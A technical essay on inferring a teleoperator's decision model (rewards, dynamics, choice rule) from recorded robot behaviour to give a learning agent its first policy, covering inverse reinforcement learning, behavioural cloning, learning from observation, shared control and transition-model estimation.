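# Inferring a Demonstrator's Decision Model from Teleoperated Behaviour to Give a Learning Agent Its First Policy

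## The problem of learning from a remotely driven agent

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance through a joystick, headset or other device. The operator watches the scene and chooses the robot's actions, and a computer can record both. Roboticists use these recordings to train robots to do the same work alone. The recordings also help when a robot has to work beside a teleoperated one without being told what the operator intends. In both cases, the learning system needs a policy, a rule for choosing or predicting actions, before it has any experience of its own.

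*LocoPilot* (2026) describes a robot that learns from its own operator's driving. One operator steered a mobile robot that handles objects and recorded 289 demonstrations, 259 of grasping and 30 of pushing. The developers used 258 of them to fine-tune a vision-language-action model (a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands) and kept 31 back as a check. The trained model then drove the robot through the same interface as the operator. This approach is convenient because an operator's commands are already in the robot's terms, whereas when people demonstrate a task with their own hands, somebody has to work out the robot's equivalent of each movement.

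*Non-optimal Semi-autonomous Agent Behavior Policy Recognition* (Lelerre and Mouaddib, 2016) deals with robots that work beside each other to guard a site or a coastline. When an operator takes over one robot, the autonomous ones must fit their movements around it. They can see what it does but do not know its plan. Lelerre and Mouaddib think the usual assumption that it will act optimally is unrealistic, because operators get stressed, hesitate and have their own preferences, in too many combinations to model in advance.

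An observer has a record of what happened and wants to know what decision problem the demonstrator was solving, well or badly. The demonstrator is whoever makes the observed choices, whether a human operator or an expert program. In the example used throughout, a robot has to get from a start cell to a goal. The short route takes 2 moves and passes through one dark cell. The long route takes 4 moves, all through lit cells. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and entering the dark cell adds a further penalty *d*, which the observer does not know. Once the robot sets off along a route, it keeps to it. The observer watches ten runs, and the operator takes the long route in eight of them.

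### The decision problem in symbols

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, call it by far the most popular model of an observed agent. It has five parts:

$$M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states, here the cells the robot can occupy, and $A$ is the set of actions, here the moves. The transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the immediate payoff, which is −1 for an ordinary move and −(1 + *d*) for the move into the dark cell. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The example can use $\gamma = 1$ because every run ends at the goal.

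"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains all the information relevant to what happens next and to what the agent should do. An operator who avoids the dark cell today because the robot hit something there yesterday violates this assumption, unless the state includes a record of the collision.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on, averaged over whatever is random:

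$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_t \sim \pi\right]$$

Nobody has to add up whole futures to find this number. The value of a state is the reward for the next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. That relation is the Bellman equation, and for the best possible policy it reads:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s')\right]$$

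On the long route, the lit cell next to the goal has value −1, the cell before it −2, and so on back to the start, where the long route has value −4. The short route has value −(2 + *d*). For larger problems, an algorithm called value iteration computes the values. It begins with any guess at $V$, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that the guesses converge on $V^{*}$, but that the method needs the whole transition model and becomes computationally demanding as the number of states and actions grows.

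The quantity inside the brackets has its own name, the Q-function:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s')$$

$Q^{*}$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal agent picks an action with the highest $Q^{*}$ in every state.

Such an agent would take the same route every time, unless the two routes happened to tie, and the operator in the example took both. The observer therefore needs a choice rule, an assumed link between rewards and actions that leaves room for variation. The most common one is softmax choice:

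$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the action with the highest Q. If one action's Q is higher than another's by $\Delta$, the demonstrator is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely to take it, so the worse an action is, the less often the demonstrator takes it.

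Transport economists derived the same formula in a different way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes a model in which a traveller adds a random error to the utility of each route and takes the route with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow the type-I extreme-value distribution, which is bell-like, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. In this model, a large $\beta$ means small errors.

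The Q in the exponent can be defined in different ways. With $Q^{*}$, the demonstrator may make a mistake now but expects to make none later. Suresh, in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a Q that averages over the demonstrator's later softmax choices. Tran and colleagues describe a "soft" Bellman equation, in which the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. These versions can give different probabilities in long tasks, but they agree in the two-route example because each run has only one real choice, at the start.

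### From a record to a first policy

With these pieces, the observer can first estimate the decision problem, meaning the states, actions, transition model, rewards and choice rule. It then solves the estimated problem with value iteration or another planner to get the starting policy. Finally, it revises that policy as new evidence comes in.

Hardly anyone estimates all the parts at once. The usual task is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Suresh says the typical IRL learner already has the expert's states, actions and transition model. Lelerre and Mouaddib assume even more, starting with an MDP that the robot's designers have already written down. They solve it, use the optimal policy as their first prediction of what the operator will do, and correct it whenever the operator does something else.

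Behavioural cloning skips the decision problem altogether. It treats the record as a list of questions and answers, "in this state, which action?", and fits a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ by ordinary supervised learning, for instance by minimising

$$-\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the recorded state-action pairs. For the two routes the best fit is simply a policy that goes the long way with probability 0.8. Hanawal, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Policies for Markov Decision Processes from Data*, use the names direct and indirect for the two approaches: a direct method fits the actions, and an indirect method goes by way of the MDP. Their own method shows how alike the two can look on paper. It fits a policy of exactly the softmax form, but the exponent holds a weighted sum of features of the state and action, with whatever weights match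 the data. In an indirect method the exponent holds a Q-function that the observer has computed from rewards and transitions. If somebody blocks the lit corridor, the observer can change $T$ and compute the Q-function again. The fitted weights offer no such handle.

Cloning needs only recorded pairs and a sufficiently flexible model, with no reward, no transition model and no access to the robot during training. It also works often enough to have become the standard method. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, describe it as the dominant way to train general-purpose robot manipulation policies. In *TeleDex* (2026), a deliberately plain cloned policy, trained on 120 teleoperated episodes, put a banana and an orange on a plate in 16 of 20 simulated trials. Twenty trials are few, but the result suggests that a modest set of recordings can be enough for a simple task.

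When the cloned policy acts, a small error takes the robot to a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where the next error is likely to be larger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a low error on recorded actions does not guarantee success on the robot, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how fast errors compound. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the clone disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, measured on the demonstrator's own states. The classic bound on the reward lost is of order $H^2\epsilon$, because the clone can make a mistake at any of the $H$ steps, and one mistake can ruin all the steps after it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this bound is too pessimistic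 for many problems. If the demonstrator follows a fixed deterministic rule that the model class can represent, fitting with the logarithmic loss above reduces the bound's growth from quadratic to linear in $H$. The demonstrator need not be optimal. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled so that task length alone could not inflate them, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

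Imitation error can be much worse when actions are continuous, as joint torques are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator suffers an error that grows exponentially with $H$, even though the system damps out disturbances and the expert is itself smooth and deterministic. In their proof, the data fit two different systems, each with its own expert, and a policy that imitates well on the recorded states will destabilise one of them. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the paper also finds ways to avoid the problem, including more varied demonstrations and policies that commit to several actions at a time. The result depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, and it also applies to the indirect route, IRL, as long as the learner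 has no further contact with the environment.

So the indirect route usually requires a transition model or a robot on which to try things out, and it is these, not the inferred reward alone, that cure compounding errors. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that IRL, unlike cloning, assumes the agent can interact with the environment for the reinforcement learning that follows the reward estimate. Hanawal and colleagues object that nobody knows the dynamics everywhere in a large problem, and that repeatedly solving MDPs is slow. A policy from a faulty estimate can also fail anywhere, including in cells the operator crossed on every run, whereas a cloned policy tends to fail where the operator never went.

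In return, the indirect approach may carry over to new conditions. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If it clones the expert, it learns to turn right at a certain junction but doesn't know what to do at junctions the expert never visited. If it has instead learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while leaving the reward function intact. This advantage depends on the observer having found the right reward function. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward function that reproduces today's routes may not predict what travellers will do after a road closure or a new toll.

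### Predicting the operator and replacing the operator

A starting policy can be used to predict what the operator will do next or to control the learner's own actions. Arora and Doshi divide applications of IRL this way. Helicopter control is an example of the second use, since the learner inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and then flew advanced manoeuvres. Taxi route planning is used for prediction, as is the surveillance problem of Lelerre and Mouaddib, who say they learn the operator's policy to coordinate with it, not to imitate it.

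Forecasting the operator and giving a learner its first policy call for different treatment of mistakes. If the operator carelessly takes the short route two times in ten, a good forecast should reflect that rate. A learner that takes over the driving has no reason to copy this carelessness, and might well do better to take the highest-Q action every time.

Forecasting and acting also call for different measures of success. Lelerre and Mouaddib count wrongly predicted actions, which makes sense for a forecast. A learner that acts is better judged by how much value its policy loses compared with the demonstrator's, with both evaluated under the true reward. Arora and Doshi call this loss the inverse learning error. It can be zero when the two policies differ but are equally good, and large when they differ in a single crucial state.

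Errors also have different effects depending on whether the model is predicting the operator's actions or controlling the robot. While the operator is driving, a wrong one-step forecast does not move the robot, and the operator's actual move corrects it at once. When the learner is in control, its error changes the robot's state, and it has to act from there. It learns to correct its errors from the results of its own actions, usually through reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues report that on some tasks a cloned policy trained further in this way became faster than human teleoperation.

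### Why the operator might take the long way

At least three explanations fit the ten runs, and each concerns a different part of the estimate.

The operator may dislike the dark cell, perhaps because the camera is useless there. In that case *d* is large, and the reward function $R$ explains the behaviour. Or the operator may hold a false belief about the cell, for example that the robot often gets stuck in it. Then *d* could be zero, and the explanation is the operator's believed dynamics, a transition model that differs from the real $T$. Or the operator may hesitate and choose partly at random when the two routes seem about equally good. The choice rule then explains the behaviour, and ten runs are weaker evidence about *d* than they look. These explanations can also combine.

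An observer that only has to forecast an eleventh run in the same place doesn't need to choose among the three explanations, since all of them can be tuned to make the long route about as likely as it was before. A learner that takes over the controls does need to choose, because it should copy the detour if the dark cell really carries a high penalty, but go straight through if the operator was merely wrong about the cell.

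## What the observer can see of states and actions

All three explanations of the detour assume that the robot crossed the recorded cells and that the operator chose the recorded moves. Neither is certain in teleoperation. The logged states usually come from the robot's sensors, whereas the operator decided by looking at a camera image. The logged actions may be the commands that reached the motors, which can differ from what the operator wanted. Sometimes no actions are logged, and the observer has only the robot's movements as evidence.

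### Between the operator's decision and the record

A robot's laser scanner can map the dark cell even when the operator's screen is black. An observer that takes its states from the scanner then assumes the operator knew what the scanner detected, so a sensible detour looks like two wasted moves. Recording the video feed helps, but operators also act on what they remember from a minute ago, which no single frame contains.

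Delay separates an action from the state that prompted it. Suppose the picture and the command together take half a second to travel, and the robot drives at 0.4 metres per second. If an operator brakes on seeing an obstacle 1 metre away, the motors stop when the obstacle is 80 centimetres away. An observer that pairs each command with the robot's position when the command arrives will conclude that the operator is comfortable at 80 centimetres. If the delay is constant, the observer can correct for it by shifting the command log relative to the position log. This is harder with experienced operators, who anticipate the delay and brake early, so the state they respond to also includes the commands still on their way.

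The interface also limits the motions an operator can command. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used a robot arm whose hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more. The joystick controls two of these six at a time, and a button switches between three modes, so operators have to split a diagonal reach into pieces. If the observer leaves the current mode out of the state, the corners in the path will seem unnecessary. If the state includes the mode, and pressing the button counts as an action with a small penalty, the same path can be optimal. Speed limits also hide information, since a joystick pushed to its stop shows only that the operator wanted at least that speed.

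No sensor records the operator's intention. When a hand moves towards a table holding a canteen, a block and a cup, the first part of the movement may be the same for all three. Javdani and colleagues make the goal $g$ part of the state, $s = (x, g)$, where $x$ is the visible situation and $g$ stays fixed for the run. The observer cannot see $g$, so it keeps a probability for each possible goal. This turns the MDP into a partially observable one, or POMDP, in which an agent has to act on probabilities over states because it cannot see the state itself. If the state leaves out $g$, an operator who fetches the cup on some runs and the block on others will appear to choose at random, and the observer will estimate too low a $\beta$ even if the operator made no mistakes.

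Finally, something may block the observer's own view. Suppose a wall hides everything between the start and the goal in the two-route example. The observer can still tell the routes apart with a clock, because one takes 2 moves and the other 4. If the robot sometimes pauses on the way, the time is only evidence, and the observer has to add up the probabilities of all the hidden paths that fit it:

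$$P(\text{what was seen}) = \sum_{\text{hidden paths}} P(\text{what was seen, hidden path})$$

Those probabilities depend on the operator's policy, which is what the observer is trying to infer. The usual solution is to guess a policy, use it to fill the gaps, refit the policy to the completed record, and repeat. This works well when the gaps are short, but when they are long, most of the data in the completed record comes from the guess. An observer that starts by assuming the operator is nearly optimal will then conclude that the operator is nearly optimal.

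### Learning from movements alone

Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, show how much a learner can gain from watching a mentor agent without seeing its actions. The learner explores an environment by trial and error while observing each state the mentor passes through. It knows its own reward function in advance but not the transition model.

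The learner counts the mentor's transitions. If the mentor left state $s$ ten times and went to $s'$ on eight of them, the estimate of $P_m(s' \mid s)$ is 0.8. These are probabilities of moving from state to state, with no action in them. Price and Boutilier add them to the Bellman equation as one more option (rewards here depend only on the state):

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\left\{ \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \right\}$$

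The first term inside the braces is the usual one, the value of the learner's own best action. The second is the value of doing whatever the mentor does. If the learner can do everything the mentor does, the second term adds nothing in principle, because the first already includes the mentor's unknown action. In practice, it improves the learner's estimates. A beginner spreads its few visits to a state over all its actions, so it has poor estimates of where each one leads, whereas a mentor that nearly always takes the same action there soon provides a good estimate for that action. The learner can therefore work out that a distant state is valuable, and head for it, before it has learned which of its own actions will take it there.

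$R$ is the learner's reward function, and the mentor's may be quite different. Suppose the learner in the two-route example steers by laser and is unaffected by the dark, so the long route is worth −4 to it and the short one −2. From the ten runs it can calculate that doing as the operator does is worth 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−2) = −3.6. This is a guaranteed minimum, available before the learner has moved. Once the learner has tried the short route itself, the first term rises to −2 and the operator's example no longer matters. Behavioural cloning would have copied the operator's preference for the long route along with the knowledge of the map. But this method doesn't infer what the operator wants, so it can't predict what the operator would do if the map changed.

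An estimate based on one or two of the mentor's visits to a state may be badly wrong, so Price and Boutilier attach an uncertainty to both the mentor-based value estimate and the learner's own. They start each set of transition probabilities from a few imaginary counts, add the observed counts, and compute a standard deviation $\sigma$ of the resulting value. The learner then compares the lower bounds $V - c\sigma$, where $c$ sets how cautious it is, and uses the estimate with the higher bound. As the learner gains experience, its own bound tightens and the mentor's influence fades.

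To act on the mentor's term, the learner chooses the action whose estimated outcomes are most like the mentor's. This guess is often wrong early on, so the learner keeps trying other actions part of the time.

The tests all use small simulated grids, each built to show one mechanism, with mentors that act almost optimally. The hardest is a 25 × 25 maze with 286 obstacles, where the best path takes 133 steps. With a mentor, the learner had a reliable value function after about 20,000 steps. Without one, an identical learner needed about 200,000 and had not reached the goal in the first 20,000. *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Price and Boutilier, reports about 150,000 steps for the unaided learner in the same maze, so the speed-up is between about seven and ten times. The gain was smaller on an open 10 × 10 grid. It grew on a 13 × 13 grid, and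 shrank without disappearing when 40% of moves went astray instead of 10%.

Another maze tested the case where the mentor and the learner have different rewards. On the way to its own goal, the mentor regularly took a shortcut lined with cells that send an agent back to the start. A beginner moving at random rarely gets through such a passage without being sent back, and both learners first settled on a longer route. The learner with a mentor then discovered the shortcut from the mentor's transitions and nearly doubled the rate at which it reached its goal.

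The confidence test proved useful in a grid with four walled-off islands, each containing a reward of 5, while the real goal was worth only 1. The learner initially guessed that a mentor might be able to step diagonally onto an island, and the mentor never went near enough to disprove this. The learner consistently got stuck beside the islands without the test, but consistently escaped when it used the test and did only slightly worse than a learner with no mentor.

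All this depends on the strong assumptions that the learner sees the mentor's state completely, shares its state space and can reproduce its moves, and that neither agent affects the other. The last assumption rules out the patrolling robots of Lelerre and Mouaddib as soon as two of them need the same corridor. Price and Boutilier relax the assumption that the learner can reproduce the mentor's moves, and their results show how much it matters. Their mentor could move north, south, east and west, while the learner could move north, south, north-east and south-west. The learner kept returning to states where the mentor had gone east, searching for an action it did not have, and in the long run did worse than a learner with no mentor.

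Their remedy is to test statistically whether any of the learner's actions matches the mentor's in a given state. If none does, the learner drops the extra term, which can discard too much. In one grid, the mentor stepped east into a river three cells wide, with a penalty of 0.2 per step, and the learner stopped at the bank because it could not copy that step. When Price and Boutilier let it search for a detour of up to three moves back to the mentor's path, it crossed the river and found the best route. The unaided learner found the goal in only one of ten runs.

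### Putting the actions back

A more common approach is to reconstruct the missing actions and then treat them as recorded. This requires an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and gives the probability of each action that could have connected them. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) is the standard early example. The robot first moves on its own and records its actions and the resulting states. It fits an inverse model to these records, uses the model to label each step of the demonstration with an action, and then applies ordinary behavioural cloning.

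There is a catch in the middle step, and the definitions in Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, make it easy to see. Written out, the inverse model is

$$p(a \mid s, s') = \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} T(s' \mid s, a')\, \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the training data. If only one action leads from $s$ to $s'$, $\pi$ cancels out and the label is certain. But a robot that stands against a wall stays where it is whether the operator pushes forward or lets go of the joystick. If the robot tried both equally often while exploring, the model will give each a probability of one half, even for an operator who always lets go. Later versions reduce this mismatch. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) describes one that runs the cloned policy, refits the inverse model to the new transitions, labels the demonstration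 again and repeats, so that the training data come to resemble the demonstrator's behaviour.

Learning the dynamics through exploration can also take a great deal of data, as *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) points out. In its method, the observer first sorts the transitions in the demonstrations into a few unnamed kinds, called latent actions, and learns which kind the demonstrator chooses in which state. The robot tries out its real actions only after this, to find out which of them produces which kind.

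State-only methods also help when copying the actions would be wrong. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a slow robot learning from a fast one, and note that even two robots of the same make differ once a battery runs down or a load gets heavier. The learner can then aim for the states the demonstrator visited and find its own actions to reach them.

Since about 2024 most of the effort has gone into latent actions from video. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) traces the line from video games to robots, where the latent actions serve as substitute labels for training large vision-language-action models. The basic design has two networks. One looks at a frame $o$ and the next frame $o'$ and compresses the change into a short list of numbers $z$. The other sees only $o$ and $z$ and has to redraw the next frame:

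$$z = f(o, o'), \qquad \hat{o}' = g(o, z), \qquad \text{minimise } \lVert o' - \hat{o}' \rVert^2$$

Since $g$ already has the current frame, $z$ only needs to encode what changed, which ideally corresponds to the agent's action.

In real footage, many other things change. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove for a linear version of the design that if the background varies enough, every optimal solution puts information about the next frame's background into $z$. They found the same fault in a working model, using pairs of videos that show two different-looking robots performing the same movement. They computed $z$ from a first frame with one robot and a second frame with the other. When the model used this $z$ to predict what followed the first frame, it drew the second robot. By a standard measure of image accuracy, the prediction lost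 7.3 decibels against the correct next frame but only 1.9 against the frame with the second robot. $z$ therefore encoded part of the next frame's appearance, which is of little use for inferring how the arm moved.

*LAFP* (2026) cites several studies in which labelling around 10% of the data with real actions significantly improved later imitation. Lee and colleagues explain that a label that doesn't depend on the background forces $z$ to ignore the background. For the same reason, they recommend optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, which needs no human labelling. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 versions of the design and found that adding optical flow made the results worse. The two findings may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues' proof requires a target that hardly changes with the background,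 and raw optical flow includes any movement of the camera or the scenery. They checked their argument with true actions and the true effects of those actions, which are much cleaner targets than a flow estimate.

Bu and colleagues also give the clearest measure of how much latent actions help on a real robot. They trained a vision-language model on latent actions from video before the usual training on robot commands, and compared it with a model that skipped the video stage. Over four tasks with a robot arm, the model trained on video succeeded in 317 of 400 attempts and the other in 259. It also learned faster, succeeding 85% of the time after 10,000 steps of the final training, while the other model had reached 76% after 40,000.

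This gives a learner a better start, but the final training stage still needs recorded actions. *GeoLAM* (2026) needs them too. It learns its latent actions from videos of people alone, but then trains the policy on labelled robot demonstrations. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) goes further and tests a robot on picking up and placing bread after it has seen only human videos of that task, although it had labelled demonstrations of other tasks.

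It is still unclear whether latent actions work better than a plain inverse dynamics model for an observer of teleoperated robots. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes comparing the two with equal amounts of robot data, and argues that equal performance would substantially weaken the case for learning from passive video. Teleoperation logs usually contain the commands, which makes the inverse model easy to train. Latent actions have more to offer when the observer watches somebody else's robot or a person.

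### When software shares the controls

Even a complete log of actions can be misleading if the operator wasn't controlling the robot alone. Many teleoperated robots use shared control, in which software helps the operator steer. The operator gives an input $u$, the software adds a command $a$, and the next state depends on both.

To help, the software needs to know what the operator is trying to do. Javdani and colleagues infer it with Bayes' rule. They assume that an operator with goal $g$ follows a softmax-like policy $\pi_g$, based on the cost of reaching $g$. After inputs $u_0, \dots, u_t$ in situations $x_0, \dots, x_t$,

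$$P(g \mid u_0, \dots, u_t) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=0}^{t} \pi_g(u_k \mid x_k)$$

If someone who wants the cup is three times as likely to push left as someone who wants the block, three pushes to the left multiply the odds that the demonstrator wants the cup by 27.

Most earlier systems waited until one goal was nearly certain and then helped with that one. Javdani and colleagues let the software help while it is still unsure. Planning perfectly under uncertainty is too slow for a live robot, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimisation: at each moment, the software chooses its command as if it were about to learn the operator's goal. For each goal it computes $Q_g(x, u, a)$, here the expected cost of finishing the task after command $a$, and it picks the command with the lowest average,

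$$\min_{a} \sum_{g} P(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a)$$

The software immediately chooses a command that serves every goal. When the goals call for opposite commands, their effects largely cancel and the operator's input decides the movement. The software never makes a move just to learn the operator's goal, because it plans as though that goal is about to be revealed. This would be a serious flaw in many problems, but here the operator keeps supplying information through the joystick.

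They tested this in two teleoperation studies. In the first, ten participants picked up objects with a robot arm. With hindsight optimisation, they were faster and used the joystick less than with the older method, but they felt less in control and, if anything, preferred the older method. The second study had a harder task, in which participants used the joystick and three modes described above to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. The fork has to point downwards whichever bite the person wants, so the robot can help from the start. The older method's confidence was high enough for it to help only 31% of the time. With hindsight optimisation, the 22 participants in the analysis succeeded more often and finished faster than with either the older method or no help, and eight of them never had to switch modes. A fully automatic arm was faster still, but it chose the bite itself,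 and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

Suppose an observer has only the recorded motion from a system like this, and the operator is indifferent between the two routes and steers towards each half the time. Whenever the operator heads for the dark cell, the software turns the robot onto the long, lit route with probability 0.6. The record then shows the long route in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of runs. The two routes differ in value by $d - 2$, so an observer that assumes softmax choice with $\beta = 1$ will solve $e^{d-2} = 0.8/0.2$ and get $d \approx 3.4$. The true value is 2, because the operator is indifferent. More runs will not correct this error, because the observer attributes the combined behaviour of the operator and the software to the operator's preferences alone.

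Whether an observer needs the operator's joystick inputs or only the combined motion depends on its purpose. A learner that will replace both the operator and the software can clone the combined motion, because that motion did the job. An observer inferring the operator's rewards needs the joystick inputs. A learner that will take over the joystick while the software keeps running also needs them, because if it cloned the combined motion, the robot would get the software's help twice.

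Assistance software's own steering can also distort its prediction of the operator's goal. Javdani and colleagues note that many goal predictors use only where the robot started and where it is now. If the software has been steering towards the cup, the robot is closer to the cup, so such a predictor assigns a higher probability to the cup being the operator's goal. The software then steers towards it more strongly. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by computing the probabilities from the operator's inputs alone.

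That removes the software's commands from the evidence, but not its influence on the operator. Their model assumes that people steer as if unassisted, but their own recordings show otherwise. One participant who liked the assistance never moved the joystick along one axis in any trial, because the software always handled that direction. Participants who disliked it often pushed against it. In the feeding task, the camera sometimes misjudged where a bite was, and the software kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. An observer without access to the software's commands may mistake those corrections for a change of mind about which bite to eat.

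## Estimating how the world responds to actions

With a reliable log of states and actions, the observer can estimate the transition model $T$ that planning requires. The estimate describes how the robot actually responds, not how the operator believes it responds.

### Counting and regression

Each step of the log gives a state, the action taken there and the next state. If the problem has finitely many states, the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the one that makes the log most probable, is a relative frequency:

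$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{N(s, a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the operator took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that the next state was $s'$.

Suppose the floor in the two-route example is slippery, so a move sometimes leaves the robot where it was. At the start cell, the log contains ten attempts to enter the lit corridor, eight of them successful, and two attempts to enter the dark cell, both successful. The estimated success rates are 0.8 and 1, but two attempts are too few to conclude that the dark cell is more reliable to enter. If its true rate were also 0.8, both attempts would still succeed 64% of the time. Adding imaginary counts, as Price and Boutilier also do, reduces this problem. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each move, both estimates are 0.75. A move the operator never tried gets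 an estimate of 0.5, which comes entirely from the imaginary counts.

Accurate estimates take many visits. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for an action with $k$ possible outcomes,

$$N \ge \frac{k^2}{4\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k^2}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

visits are enough to keep the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth from then on, with probability $1-\delta$. They measure the error by variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For a move that either works or fails, this is simply the error in the success rate. To get within 0.05 with 95% probability, the formula asks for about 3,000 visits. That is cautious, and a few hundred would usually do, but the number is for one action in one state.

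A robot with continuous positions and speeds hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the observer has to fit an equation instead of counting. Abbeel and Ng use

$$x_{t+1} = A\,\phi(x_t) + B\,u_t + w_t$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command, $\phi$ a fixed list of features of the state, and $w$ random noise. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. Regularised linear regression picks, for each row $k$, the coefficients that minimise

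$$\sum_t \left(x_{t+1,k} - A_k\,\phi(x_t) - B_k\,u_t\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\left(\lVert A_k\rVert^2 + \lVert B_k\rVert^2\right)$$

The last term penalises large coefficients, and it determines their values where the data do not. Every step in the log now affects the predictions for every state, including states nobody visited. This is a great advantage if the equation has the right form.

### What a skilled operator never shows

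A better demonstrator often provides less coverage, meaning that its demonstrations visit less of the state-action space. The 25 × 25 maze in Price and Boutilier's tests has 339 free cells with four moves each, or 1,356 state-action pairs. A mentor that follows the 133-step best path without a mistake shows at most 133 of these pairs, about a tenth.

Regression alone may not recover how actions affect the world. Suppose an operator keeps a robot in the middle of a corridor. The robot's distance from the middle is $x$, and a steering command $u$ adds to it, so $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. The operator always steers halfway back, $u_t = -0.5x_t$, so $x$ halves at every step. If an observer fits $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$ to the log, every pair with $a - 0.5b = 0.5$ fits perfectly, including the true pair, $a = 1$, $b = 1$. A light penalty on large coefficients selects roughly $a = 0.4$, $b = -0.2$,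 which gets the direction of steering wrong. This model would still predict the operator's own runs without error, but an occasional steering command that departed from the operator's rule would be enough to show that the model is wrong.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) derives a general result of this kind for models learned from complex observations such as images. When the demonstrator's actions vary too little in a situation, a model can accurately predict the effects of the demonstrator's behaviour but be much less accurate for any alternative.

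A longer log from the same demonstrator may not help estimate the effects of actions the demonstrator never takes. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with a demonstrator who always takes action 0 and always gets outcome 0. In one possible world, action 1 would also give outcome 0, and in another it would give outcome 1. Both worlds produce the same log, however long it runs.

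Even when a log contains every action, a model trained on it can misjudge the effects of those actions if the demonstrator reacts to something the log omits. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. If the skipper does this perfectly, the boat holds its course at every rudder angle, and a model that lacks the current as an input will predict that the rudder has no effect. The same error may occur when an operator reacts to the sound of straining motors and the log doesn't record it.

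### Learning from the operator and then from failure

Reinforcement learning usually deals with poor coverage by exploring. Kearns and Singh's $E^3$ algorithm steers the system towards poorly modelled states until its model is accurate for all the states within reach. Abbeel and Ng object that this would crash a helicopter. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored too aggressively, moving the sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke up in mid-air.

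Their algorithm never explores on purpose. It takes the reward function, the horizon $H$ and the distribution of starting states as given, and estimates only $T$:

1. The teacher, their word for the demonstrator, performs the task $N_T$ times. Save the trajectories and average the total reward.
2. Fit $\hat T$ to all the trajectories saved so far, by counting or by regression.
3. Compute a policy that is nearly optimal for the fitted model.
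4. Run this policy $k_1$ times on the real system. Save these trajectories too, and average the total reward.
5. If the average is no more than $\alpha/2$ below the teacher's, stop and return the policy. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The policy in step 4 is always a serious attempt at the task. If it fails, it fails because the model was wrong about something the policy relied on, and the failed runs supply data on exactly that.

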